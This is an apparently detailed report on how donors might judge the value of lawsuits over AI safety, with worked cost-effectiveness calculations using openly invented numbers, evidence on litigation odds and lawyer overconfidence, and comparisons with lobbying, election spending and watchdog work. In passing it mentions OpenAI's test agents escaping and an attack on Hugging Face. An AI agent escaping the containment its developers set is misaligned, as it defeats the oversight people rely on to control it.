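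Vetted Causes, a group that reviews animal charities, pointed out that a charity could lower its score by saving money. Suppose Legal Impact for Chickens had achieved the same result in the Costco case for $1,566. The case would then have had very little weight in the average, and the podcasts and law school talks much more. Even if the cheaper case had earned a perfect 7, the overall score would have dropped from 3.7 to about 2.3.

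One reply was that the group would have spent the other $202,862 on something else, which would also have counted toward the score. That may be true, but a measure of cost-effectiveness should not fall when a charity gets the same result for less money.

Weighting by cost would have been sound if each score had measured benefit per dollar. The weighted average would then have equalled total benefit divided by total cost, which is what a donor wants to know. On such a measure, making the Costco case 130 times cheaper should have made its score 130 times higher, but the scale stopped at 7.

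The evaluator had warned readers to treat the result with particular caution, since one case made up almost the whole score. It also thought the score might be too low, because a dismissed suit could still influence later ones in ways that take years to appear. For its 2024 recommendations, it dropped the 1-to-7 scores and divided estimated impact by cost directly. It also started to assess the reasoning and evidence that each charity's work would lead to the results the charity wanted.

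#### High estimates and no recommendation

By 2025 Legal Impact for Chickens had achieved more. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Legal Impact for Chickens* (2025) credits the group with five lawsuits since its founding and a ruling that societies for the prevention of cruelty to animals can sue agricultural companies for cruelty. An investigation the group sponsored led the poultry company Foster Farms to announce new welfare policies. Its letters demanding changes from the retailer Rural King improved conditions for about 600,000 chicks a year without a lawsuit.

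The Rural King result is encouraging for small legal groups, because a letter costs far less than a suit. The letter probably worked because the company believed a suit would follow, so a group that never sues might not get the same response.

The evaluator's new method produced some very large estimates. A discussion under *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations* compares those for two charities, measured in suffering-adjusted days, a unit that accounts for how long and how intensely an animal suffers and for its species' capacity to suffer. The evaluator estimated that Legal Impact for Chickens would avert 343 such days per dollar in future, compared with 10 for Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, a Brazilian group that persuades institutions to serve less meat. It recommended the Brazilian group despite its lower estimate.

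The estimate for the litigation programme also ranged widely, from about 30 animals affected per dollar on conservative assumptions to 1,298 on optimistic ones, according to *ACE's 2025 Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for LIC*, a post by Vetted Causes. Outsiders can't check either figure because the calculations are confidential.

A rough comparison shows how much these figures depend on future victories. Legal Impact for Chickens had revenue of $859,000 in 2024. If it spent all of that on litigation, the conservative figure implies that it affected about 26 million animals. The optimistic figure implies about 1.1 billion, or roughly one in eight chickens raised on American farms each year. The Rural King letters helped 600,000 animals a year. The group has not won a ruling that changed practice across the industry, though a single one could close that gap.

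This was the evaluator's main reason for passing the group over. It found the analysis promising but "ultimately based on hypothetical future scenarios", and considered the group's record only moderate evidence that its strategy would work. It could not say more without revealing information that might damage the group's cases. It also said it is averse to recommending charities with a lack of past successes, widely varying possible outcomes, a low probability of a very large impact, or unknown probabilities.

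Vasco Grilo, a reader who raised the comparison, asked whether the evaluator would still prefer the Brazilian charity if its best guess, after considering everything, were that litigation did 34 times as much good per dollar. The reply did not answer this directly, and it mixed two objections. One is that the estimate of 343 for litigation is probably wrong. A donor who accepted the Brazilian figure of 10 but thought the true figure for litigation was less than 3% of the estimate would be right to choose the Brazilian charity. The other is that the evaluator would rather support a charity with reliable results, even if it expected litigation to do more good on average. A donor can accept the first objection without accepting the second.

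The alternative was not especially certain either. In *Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira*, Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that the programme replaces around 116 animal-based meals per dollar, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. The evaluator gave limited weight to its calculation of the suffering averted, which relied on rough guesses about how many animals each meal spares. Grilo also asked whether the same dislike of uncertainty should count against the Shrimp Welfare Project, since nobody knows whether shrimp can suffer.

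Still, the evaluator had good reasons to be stricter about public recommendations than about its own smaller grants. A recommendation directs more money, and donors who follow one expect the charity to have a track record. A foundation that makes many grants and can tolerate most of them failing does not have to meet that expectation.

AI safety litigation would do even worse by these standards. It has fewer successes than Legal Impact for Chickens, and nobody knows how likely a ruling is to prevent a catastrophe. An adviser with the same aversions would reject almost every suit over catastrophic risk, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund could support one if a single evaluator believed in it strongly enough. LASST's grants may therefore reflect how the fund makes decisions as much as any evidence about lawsuits.

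### Climate litigation

Climate campaigners have gone to court far more often than AI safety groups, but researchers have called their funders' evaluations of litigation "relatively embryonic". Nicholas Young, a legal researcher at Oxford, counts more than 3,000 climate cases in nearly 60 jurisdictions over 40 years, and concludes that their effects are mostly poorly understood. The latest systematic review found the scholarship on these effects "brief, anecdotal and speculative in nature". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the effects as "unclear but promising".

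According to Young, this ignorance causes funders several problems. They can't tell whether a lawsuit would do more than lobbying or a public campaign. They can't spread their money sensibly across safe and risky cases, because they don't know how the risks and returns compare. They may also miss harm that a case does, such as a political backlash. Some funders are trying to learn more. Prime Coalition's *Catalytic Capital in the Climate Litigation Finance Market* describes a study it commissioned of the past decade's cases, how campaigners paid for them, and where charitable money could help.

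Young proposes that anyone evaluating a case first settle seven matters that evaluators often leave unstated. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI.

| Variable | What the evaluator decides | In Garcia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Positionality | How their own background and interests might bias them | Tech Justice Law, which filed the suit, has reason to judge it a success |
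| Intervention | Which event to evaluate | The filing, the May 2025 ruling or the settlement |
| Dependent variables | Whom or what the case might have affected | Character.AI's young users, or those of every chatbot |
| Materiality | How large an effect must be to count | Count the end of open-ended chat for minors, but not a reworded warning |
| Causation | How direct the link must be | Count a change only if it would otherwise have come at least a year later |
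| Timescale | When to measure | At the settlement, or several years later |
| Impact types | Which kinds of effect to separate | Changes to the product, to the law and to public debate |

These choices can determine an evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator who looked only at the Character.AI settlement would find undisclosed terms and no binding precedent, while one who considered everything the company did in the 13 months after the filing would find that it had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Both evaluations could be accurate, but either one alone would mislead a donor about what the suit achieved.

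The framework makes evaluations easier to compare, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Young recommends constructing a counterfactual scenario, which for Character.AI would mean estimating what the company would have done under pressure from regulators and journalists alone. Two careful evaluators could fill in every row the same way and still disagree about this estimate. Young also acknowledges that better evaluations will need more money and more interest from the people who bring the cases.

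A donor could make litigation easier to evaluate by starting before the case is filed. Staff could record how the product works, what the company has already announced, which laws are pending, and what they expect to happen if nobody sues. They could repeat this after the filing, the main rulings and any settlement, following Young's advice to measure at several points. This would cost little compared with the litigation, and it would prevent the donor from redefining the goal afterwards to match the outcome.

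Share prices offer a more objective measure for some companies. If a company's shares fall further than its competitors' on the day someone sues it, investors probably expect the suit to cost it money. That would be useful evidence about deterrence, but a lower share price doesn't make a company emit less carbon or test a model more carefully. The method also works only for publicly traded companies, and a suit over one chatbot may be too small to move the share price of a company the size of Google or Meta.

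## How can a funder estimate the value of an AI safety lawsuit?

A funder has to decide whether to support a case before anyone can evaluate its results, so it has only guesses about what the case might achieve, how likely it is to succeed and what it will cost. A back-of-the-envelope calculation combines these guesses into a rough estimate of benefit per dollar. There seems to be no published calculation for an AI safety lawsuit, so the example below uses invented numbers. It can show which guesses matter most, but not whether a real suit is worth funding.

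### How Open Philanthropy makes rough estimates

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) works through the calculations for four real grants in health, animal welfare and charity fundraising. None of the four was for AI safety, although the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, funds that too.

One grant paid for tests of a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff guessed that the scanner had a 50% chance of becoming an accepted method, and that countries with 20% of the lead problem would then use it. They also guessed that paint accounts for 5% of the problem and that scanning might remove 32% of that. Multiplying these guesses gives 0.16% of all the harm from lead in poorer countries, worth about $3.6 billion.

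The staff then estimated how much of this benefit the grant would cause. They attributed 10% to the scanner's development, because the rest would depend on regulators and campaigners. They multiplied by eight because they expected the grant to bring the scanner forward by eight years, and counted 80% of the result as their own share. This gave $2.3 billion in benefits from a project costing about $350,000, a ratio of roughly 6,500 to one.

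A dollar of benefit here means the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy wanted each dollar of its health and wellbeing grants to produce slightly more than 2,000 dollars of benefit. Staff also tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs, and considered things they couldn't easily quantify, such as the quality of a group's leaders.

Their guesses could still be far off. More than a year after funding a trial of a cholesterol drug for tuberculosis, they thought they should have put its chance of success at 30% instead of 40%. They also thought the grant had probably brought the treatment forward by three years instead of one.

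### A formula for lawsuits

A lawsuit can set a harmful precedent, and it can succeed too late to matter. A formula for litigation needs to include both:

**Net value per dollar = (chance of success × chance it comes in time × share due to the donor × value of the change − expected harm) ÷ expected cost**

Suppose a lawsuit that costs $4 million would make a developer contain its test agents properly, cutting the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million. The table multiplies this value by each probability in turn.

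| Step | Invented input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the change | $100 million | $100 million |
| Suit survives the motion to dismiss | 40% | $40 million |
| Suit then succeeds | 30% | $12 million |
| Change comes in time | 50% | $6 million |
| Share due to the donor | 50% | $3 million |
| Subtract the risk of a bad precedent | 5% chance of $40 million in harm | $1 million |
| Divide by the cost | $4 million | 0.25 per dollar |

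The funder gets 25 cents of benefit for each dollar it spends, so this suit is poor value even though its expected benefit before costs is positive. If the funder pays only a quarter of the cost, it should normally claim only a quarter of the benefit, so the ratio stays the same.

The donor's share reduces the benefit here but not the harm, which makes sense if a regulator might have forced the same change without a lawsuit. If another donor would have paid for the same suit, the bad precedent might have happened anyway, so the share should reduce the harm as well. The expected harm would then fall from $2 million to $1 million, and the ratio would double to 0.5.

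A lawsuit may also bring about a change sooner than it would otherwise have happened, as Garcia's suit probably did at Character.AI. The funder could then multiply the safeguard's value per year by the number of years gained, as Open Philanthropy did with the scanner. It shouldn't also reduce the donor's share on the grounds that the change would have come eventually, because the number of years gained already accounts for that.

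### Paying in stages

A suit that a judge dismisses early costs much less than the $4 million assumed so far. If an early dismissal costs $0.3 million, the funder has a 60% chance of spending that and a 40% chance of spending the full $4 million. The expected cost falls to $1.78 million, and the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

The funder could also stop after seeing the company's documents. Suppose $1.2 million of the later spending pays for the first round of discovery, which will show that the chance of success is either 60% or zero. Both are equally likely, so the average is still 30%. If the funder stops when the chance is zero, the expected cost falls to $1.28 million and the ratio rises to 0.78. The suit would then need a 46% chance of surviving dismissal to break even, compared with 61% without the option to stop.

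*The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) compares lawsuits to research projects because a plaintiff can abandon a claim after a bad ruling, much as a drug company can abandon a drug after a failed trial. In its model, a suit that would lose money on average if pursued to the end can still be worth starting if the first stage is cheap and might reveal information that greatly changes the suit's prospects. *Litigation Risk and the Valuation of Legal Claims* (Portela, Schwartz and Aparicio Garcia, 2025) uses a similar approach, with a choice to continue or stop at several points, to value a real investment dispute.

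The documents can save the funder money only if they could lower the chance of success enough to make it stop. If they could move that chance only to 40% or 20%, the funder would continue either way, because even at 20%, and leaving precedent aside, the remaining $2.5 million would buy $5 million of expected benefit.

Grundfest and Huang model what a claim is worth to a plaintiff who wants money. A donor gains nothing from a large settlement that leaves the product unchanged, so their results apply to donors only when a settlement changes the company's conduct. Withdrawing funding partway through a case also does harm that their model doesn't cover. The client may have given up privacy and years of work for the case, and may not find anyone else to pay for the rest.

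The company may also try to outlast a funder who is likely to stop. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2024), a US congressional watchdog's report on outside funding of patent suits, says several interviewees thought defendants might settle sooner if they knew a plaintiff had plenty of money. But law firms and funders feared that revealing the exact amount would help defendants. A funder should therefore agree on the stopping points privately with the client and lawyers, and find out whether the court could make them disclose the agreement.

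The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for European cases about technology and human rights, takes a different approach. According to its *Grants overview*, a litigation grant can cover a case from the first court to the final appeal. This makes the plaintiff's threat to continue more believable. A funder can more easily afford this commitment when the average litigation grant is about €45,000 than when a case could cost millions.

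### How much each guess matters

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the version in which an early dismissal costs $0.3 million and the ratio is 0.56.

| Input | Pessimistic and optimistic guesses | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving dismissal | 25% and 50% | −0.10 and 0.81 |
| Chance of success after that | 20% and 40% | 0 and 1.12 |
| Chance of being in time | 25% and 75% | −0.28 and 1.40 |
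| Donor's share | 25% and 75% | −0.28 and 1.40 |
| Value of the change | $50 million and $200 million | −0.28 and 2.25 |
| Chance of the bad precedent | 10% and 2% | −0.56 and 1.24 |

Making any one of the six guesses pessimistic eliminates the lawsuit's estimated benefit. The estimate ranges from about $3 of harm per dollar spent when all six guesses are pessimistic to about $10 of good when all six are optimistic. By contrast, the estimated value of Open Philanthropy's scanner stayed above its bar of 2,000 when staff made any single guess pessimistic.

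The risk of a bad precedent deserves particular attention because its expected harm cancels two-thirds of the benefit. If the chance of such a precedent is above 7.5%, the suit does more harm than good in expectation. For the suit to return at least a dollar of benefit per dollar spent, the chance would have to be about 3% or less. Few lawyers could tell a 3% risk from a 7.5% risk, but they could probably reduce the risk by asking for a narrower order or declining to appeal a dismissal.

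The value of the change is the hardest input to estimate. To reach Open Philanthropy's bar of 2,000 to one, this suit would need to produce a change worth about $119 billion. A change could be worth that much if it reduced the risk of human extinction. If extinction would cost 8 billion people 30 healthy years each, and each year is worth $100,000, the figure Open Philanthropy uses, then preventing it would be worth $24 quadrillion. The suit would then reach the bar if its success cut the chance of extinction by one in 200,000. If success cut it by only one in a million, the ratio would be about 400 to one. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so a funder who relies on them can justify almost any decision.

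### The same calculation for an amicus brief

Suppose a $100,000 amicus brief raises the chance of an equally valuable ruling by half a percentage point. The ruling again has a 50% chance of coming in time, so the expected benefit is 0.5% × 50% × $100 million, or $250,000. The brief also raises the chance of the $40 million adverse precedent by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because the judges reject its argument in broad terms, for an expected loss of $40,000. The net benefit is $210,000, or $2.10 per dollar spent.

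The calculation has no separate donor's share because the half point is already the difference the brief makes. The half point is also the weakest number in the calculation.

| Points added to the chance of a good ruling | Value per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 |

A funder could try to estimate the half point by multiplying simpler guesses. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the judges are undecided on the issue, a 25% chance that the brief contains something useful that nobody else told them, and a 20% chance that this changes the ruling. The product is 0.5%. But if each guess is twice what it should be, the true figure is about 0.06%, and the brief does slightly more harm than good.

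Funders also can't learn from experience whether a brief has a small effect on rulings. If judges otherwise ruled each way about half the time, researchers would need roughly 300,000 comparable rulings to reliably detect an effect of half a percentage point, and would have to choose at random which cases got a brief. A funder could more realistically ask lawyers who know the court to read the existing briefs and say whether the new one would add anything.

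The brief has a higher expected benefit per dollar than the suit, but a lower total expected benefit ($210,000 compared with $1 million). A funder can't make up the difference by paying for five briefs in the same case, since the later ones would mostly repeat the first.

### Where the probabilities come from

A funder can start with court statistics. Law Street Media's *Will Your Lawsuit Survive Dismissal?* reports that since 2015 federal judges have fully granted half of all motions to dismiss and partly granted another quarter. The invented 40% chance of survival is therefore slightly low for an ordinary case, but it may be too high for a case based on a new theory about AI risk.

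Win rates are less helpful. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) found that plaintiffs won about 30% of the federal civil cases that courts decided in 2017, down from almost 70% in 1985. Changes in the kinds of cases explain perhaps 60% of the fall, and the rest is unexplained. These figures leave out settled cases, which may be stronger or weaker than the ones courts decide. Plaintiffs also stop bringing weak cases when judges become stricter, so the win rate can stay the same while any given case gets harder to win.

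Trials are even rarer. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* (2025) shows that only 0.7% of the federal-question cases (private disputes about federal law) that ended in the year to September 2025 had reached trial. A funder therefore has to define which settlement terms would count as success.

Breaking a case into steps helps because people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. JAMS's *What Is Your Case Really Worth?*, an article from a mediation company, gives the example of a plaintiff who must clear five hurdles and has a 75% chance of clearing each one. The chance of clearing all five is only 24%. But Lahav's *Understanding Litigation Risk* points out that this arithmetic can't correct an expert's mistake about one of the steps.

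The plaintiff's own lawyers, the obvious people to ask about a case's chances, tend to be too optimistic. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum outcome they would consider a win in a case heading for trial, and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs expected to succeed 65% of the time and did so 52% of the time. Experienced lawyers were no more accurate than others, and thinking of reasons for failure beforehand didn't help.

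Marking down every estimate by the same proportion would be a mistake, however, because the overconfidence was concentrated among lawyers who put their chances above 65%. Those who gave 45% or less were too pessimistic, predicting success in 27% of cases on average and meeting their goals in 48%. But the cases studied were mostly ordinary disputes about money in which the lawyers chose their own minimum goals, so a lawyer who gives a new AI claim a 30% chance could still be much too optimistic.

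Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the lawyers who missed their goal were pleased with the result anyway. Some misremembered the goal and said they had met it. This is another reason for a funder to record its goals before the case begins.

Merely taking a side can distort a lawyer's judgment. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a Supreme Court case or to act as judges. After 40 minutes or less, more than half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of their opponents. The share among students acting as judges was in between. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

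An independent lawyer's estimate is therefore worth paying for. Asking two lawyers, without telling them what the applicant's lawyers think, would be even better.

Commercial funders get better feedback than donors. GAO's *Third-Party Litigation Financing* (2022) explains that they take a share of the money if the plaintiff wins and can lose their investment if the plaintiff doesn't. IPWatchdog's *GAO Report on Third-Party Funding in Patent Cases* (2024) reports that almost all the funders GAO interviewed back fewer than 5% of the patent cases they investigate. A donor to AI safety may see only a handful of cases and never learn whether a ruling prevented any harm.

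### What the formula leaves out

Some cases are valuable only in combination, as in Dutz and colleagues' model. A funder who applied the formula to each case separately would reject them all, so it is better to estimate the value and cost of the whole series, accounting for the chance that someone else's case disrupts it.

A suit can also produce useful information. Suppose an early ruling has a 30% chance of showing that a legal theory is hopeless, which would save other donors $2 million. That adds $0.6 million to the net benefit and raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.90. Internal documents might be worth even more to legislators, but they enter the formula only if the funder includes them in its definition of success.

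The change itself could also make people less safe, for example by discouraging developers from testing their models. If there is a 20% chance that the change does $100 million of harm instead of $100 million of good, its expected value falls to $60 million. The suit's net value then becomes slightly negative, even if the funder's other estimates stay the same.

Šimčikas ran into many of these problems when estimating the value of five campaigns by Anima International, an animal charity, in Poland. Blocking a Polish chicken farm might move production to a country that treats chickens worse. Most of the probabilities came from the charity's staff, who were probably the people most optimistic about its work. Nearly all of one campaign's estimated future value came from an assumed 3% chance that slower-growing chickens would become the industry standard. Šimčikas also warned that a reform might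 plausibly last five years or fifty, which changes the estimate tenfold. How long a court order about AI would matter is similarly uncertain, since it might outlast several generations of models or become irrelevant with the next one.

These omissions don't cancel out in any predictable way. A funder can partly protect itself by requiring an estimated return well above break-even. For example, when Open Philanthropy pays a group to raise money for other charities, it looks for at least $2 raised per dollar spent, because otherwise small errors could mean that the grant did harm. The brief would just meet that standard, but the suit would not.

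### Should a funder be risk-neutral?

A risk-neutral funder cares only about expected value. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* takes this view, treating a near-certain return of 3,000 to one and a 10% chance of 30,000 to one as similarly acceptable. The grantmaker calls this "hits-based giving", in which most grants can fail as long as a few succeed on a large scale.

The lawsuit in the example is that kind of gamble. If the donor's share means the chance that the change would not have happened without the donation, the donation has only a 3% chance of producing a timely change. A donor who backed 50 such suits would have a 78% chance of producing at least one such change if the results were independent. But no donor is likely to back 50, and AI cases aren't independent, because one appeals court could reject a legal theory that ten of them share.

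A risk-averse funder would rather have a smaller but more certain benefit. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the square root of the good it does, so four times the benefit feels only twice as good. It would swap a 10% chance of $30 million for a certain $300,000, although the gamble is worth $3 million on average.

Donors probably have little reason to be that cautious about helping other people, because the tenth life saved matters as much as the first and one lawsuit is a small part of what donors spend on AI safety. Caution makes more sense when a failed case would damage other people's cases, but the formula already includes that damage as expected harm, so a funder who also demands a higher return because the case is risky may be penalising it twice.

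Some people don't accept expected value as a guide when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can check them. The research group Rethink Priorities has published a series of papers on the alternatives. A funder could reasonably be risk-neutral when the probabilities are known and still distrust a calculation whose result depends entirely on a guessed probability of one in 200,000.

Experienced litigation funders tend to argue for bold grants. In *The Case for Funding Courage*, Grono (2026) describes a grant to lawyers for three Eritrean refugees who accused a Canadian mining company of using forced labour. The case led Canada's Supreme Court to rule that Canadian companies could face such claims over their conduct abroad. Grono runs the Freedom Fund, which has backed more than 20 cases about modern slavery, so he has an interest in attracting donors to litigation. One win also can't show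 whether all the cases together were worth their cost.

### What to ask, and when to stop

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Litigation Track Support* (2021), a guide for applicants, asks for most of the formula's inputs. Applicants must name the remedy they want, estimate how long each court will take, and describe at least three risks or weaknesses. Two outside experts then review each application confidentially, according to the fund's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

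A funder of AI safety cases could adapt these questions:

- What would the order or settlement make the company do, and would it cover future models?
- How long would the case take with every appeal, and what might the company have released by then?
- If nobody sued, who else might force the same change? If this funder refused, who else might pay?
- What is the most damaging ruling the case could produce, and whose cases would it hurt?
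- How much will the plaintiff have spent by each stage, and what happens to the client if the money stops?
- Why is a lawsuit better than a complaint to a regulator or a letter to the company?
- What will the group do after a win, and what could it still achieve after a loss?

The answers also help the funder choose its stopping points. The thresholds in the table come from the invented example and assume that the funder wants at least a dollar of benefit per dollar spent.

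| Point in the case | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| After research, before filing | Nobody has standing, or independent lawyers put the chance of surviving dismissal below about 46% |
| After a dismissal | An appeal is more likely to create a harmful precedent than to revive the case |
| After the first documents | The chance of success is below 10%, with $2.5 million still to spend |
| When the company, a regulator or a legislature acts | What remains to be won is worth less than the remaining cost |

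Abandoning a potential lawsuit is cheapest at the research stage, before filing. The Digital Freedom Fund gives separate grants for this research, partly because it can show that an issue is unsuitable for court before a case sets a bad precedent.

When deciding whether to keep funding a case, the funder should ignore what it has already spent. If it has paid $1.5 million and finishing the case costs another $2.5 million for an expected benefit of $2 million, continuing would lose a further $500,000 on average. Conversely, a suit that looked like a poor investment at the start can be worth continuing after it survives dismissal, because the funder has already paid for the riskiest stage.

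## How does litigation compare with other spending on AI governance?

Instead of funding a lawsuit, a donor could pay for lobbying, policy research, public campaigns, election advertising or watchdog groups. Nobody has measured how much any of these reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the dangers may only appear in the future, so donors get little feedback on which strategies work. Any comparison has to rely on shorter-term results, such as laws passed and products changed.

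### Is advocacy neglected?

Most of the money goes to research. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people), and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was about 370 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for LASST over two years.

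In a September 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argued that donors neglect advocacy. In the executive summary, Rethink Priorities estimates that work to turn safety ideas into law and company practice receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that the field has three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. Both are quick estimates, and the funding estimate counts technical as well as policy research.

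Two of the four top projects in Dickens's review, talking to policymakers and writing legislation, concern AI catastrophe. The review does not rank lawsuits. "Sue OpenAI for violating its nonprofit mission" appears much further down, in a list ordered roughly from the broadest idea to the most specific. Dickens thought such a suit could make OpenAI much safer, but worried about the expense, a bad precedent and judges' leniency toward nonprofits. The review suggests supporting Musk's suit with a brief or expert testimony instead. Musk later lost because he sued too late, a reason Dickens had not listed. Dickens is not a lawyer, has no background in policy and spent three months on the whole review, so the absence of most kinds of lawsuit from it is not evidence against them.

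Money for advocacy has grown since Dickens wrote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $44.4 million of midterm spending by AI safety and populist groups, and $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. These sums may overlap, but even added together they are about 8% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year, so the imbalance Dickens described probably persists. That imbalance doesn't show whether lobbying or litigation is the better choice, because donors have neglected both.

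### Can outside donors find better grants?

Coefficient Giving makes a different argument for new donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The grantmaker claims that it can typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Good Ventures passes over some promising groups, including some conservative ones. Policy groups also benefit from donors who share their politics or nationality. Many don't want one funder to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept one more from Good Ventures.

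That match is worth less than it seems. Suppose a group does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar and the matching dollar together do 3 units of good, but Good Ventures gives up the 1 unit its dollar would have done elsewhere, so the net gain is 2. If the group were only as good as the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

Neither Dickens nor Coefficient Giving measured litigation. Coefficient Giving's article doesn't mention lawsuits, and the organization has an interest in the claim because it advises outside donors. Its AI spending has also roughly tripled since 2025, so the multiple may have changed. It would be higher if Good Ventures' marginal grants have become worse, and lower if Good Ventures now funds the opportunities it used to leave to others.

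Funders are now more constrained by staff time than by money. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals so that staff could concentrate on filling gaps in the field, according to the forum post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Investigating a $100,000 grant for an amicus brief could take just as long, for one-hundredth of the money. This may leave an opening for donors who know the law.

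### What the alternatives have achieved

#### Lobbying and drafting

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million. Since the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million, almost exactly as much as the *New York Times* spent on its AI lawsuits over the same period.

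Safety groups can't match these budgets, but they may not need to. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book that Dickens cites, found that most factors did not predict which side won. One of the best predictors was how many former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. A donor might get more from funding one experienced former legislative aide than several newcomers.

California's SB 53, which Encode sponsored, is the most encouraging result for small groups. In 2024, the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Encode's share of the credit for SB 53 is as hard to judge as LASST's for the OpenAI restructuring, since legislators, other campaigners and public opinion also contributed.

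#### Policy research

A report costs little to publish, but officials can ignore it. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that researchers should prepare rules before an accident or a new capability revives political interest. The escape of OpenAI's test agents may have revived that interest. If so, the next dollar is probably better spent on turning existing research into bills, which Dickens found very few people doing, than on new research.

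#### Public campaigns

The largest recent victories came from voters who objected to data centres. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Such bans could slow AI more than any copyright suit has. But people who oppose data centres near their homes mostly cite the environment and quality of life, and a company can answer those complaints by building somewhere else.

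The evidence on protests is more general. Dickens reports that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, in both laboratory studies and real elections, but Dickens's own rough calculation favoured talking to policymakers directly.

#### Elections

Before the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this money remained unspent, and the total includes Anthropic's contributions, which mostly supported regulation. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, including $27.9 million by those that want light regulation. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

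The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, a network with money from OpenAI's president and venture capitalists, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First, a network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Judging by OpenAI's legal bill in the xAI case, $15 million could have paid to take perhaps a dozen lawsuits as far as a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

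In the general election, the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so party probably mattered more than AI money. Populist groups that oppose the industry's political influence targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The national swing doesn't explain the defeat of one target, Jimmy Gomez, who was a Democrat, but a single race is weak evidence that the targeting worked.

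Leading the Future also lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear it less as a result. Pro-safety money may therefore have been useful even where it didn't change who won, by showing legislators that the industry's opponents can pay for advertising too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) instead attributes the industry's weak results to the public having turned against AI and the industry's super PACs mostly staying out of close races.

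#### Watchdogs

The cost of watchdog work ranges from almost nothing to a great deal. Dickens notes that one developer can run a website tracking companies' safety practices as a side project. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Epoch publishes data on AI progress. Both groups also do a lot of other research, so these sums overstate what their watchdog work costs.

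Investigators can establish facts much sooner than litigants can through discovery, but they usually need the company's cooperation, whereas a court can compel it. Their findings can also lead to a lawsuit or help legislators decide what to ask.

The next table compares the options by speed, who can stop them, and how long a success lasts. Its entries are judgments based on the cases so far.

| Option | Speed | Who can block it | How lasting a win is | What a marginal dollar buys |
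|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Weeks for some product changes, years for a ruling | Judges, or a client who settles | A precedent can last decades; a voluntary change can end at any time | A brief, expert evidence or a case's expenses |
| Lobbying and drafting | Months to several years | Committee chairs, a governor or president, and later the courts | Until legislators repeal it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down | Part of an experienced lobbyist's salary, or a draft bill |
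| Policy research | Months to write, often years before anyone uses it | Officials who ignore it | Until the technology outgrows it | A detailed proposal, or one more report |
| Public campaigns | Days for press coverage, years for a law | Voters who care more about other things | Short, unless it produces a law | A protest, a video or a test of which messages work |
| Election spending | Fixed by the election calendar | Voters, or a richer opponent | Two years in the House, six in the Senate | Advertising, often in a race already full of it |
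| Watchdog work | Weeks to months | Companies that refuse access | As long as somebody keeps watching | Time to read filings or test a company's claims |

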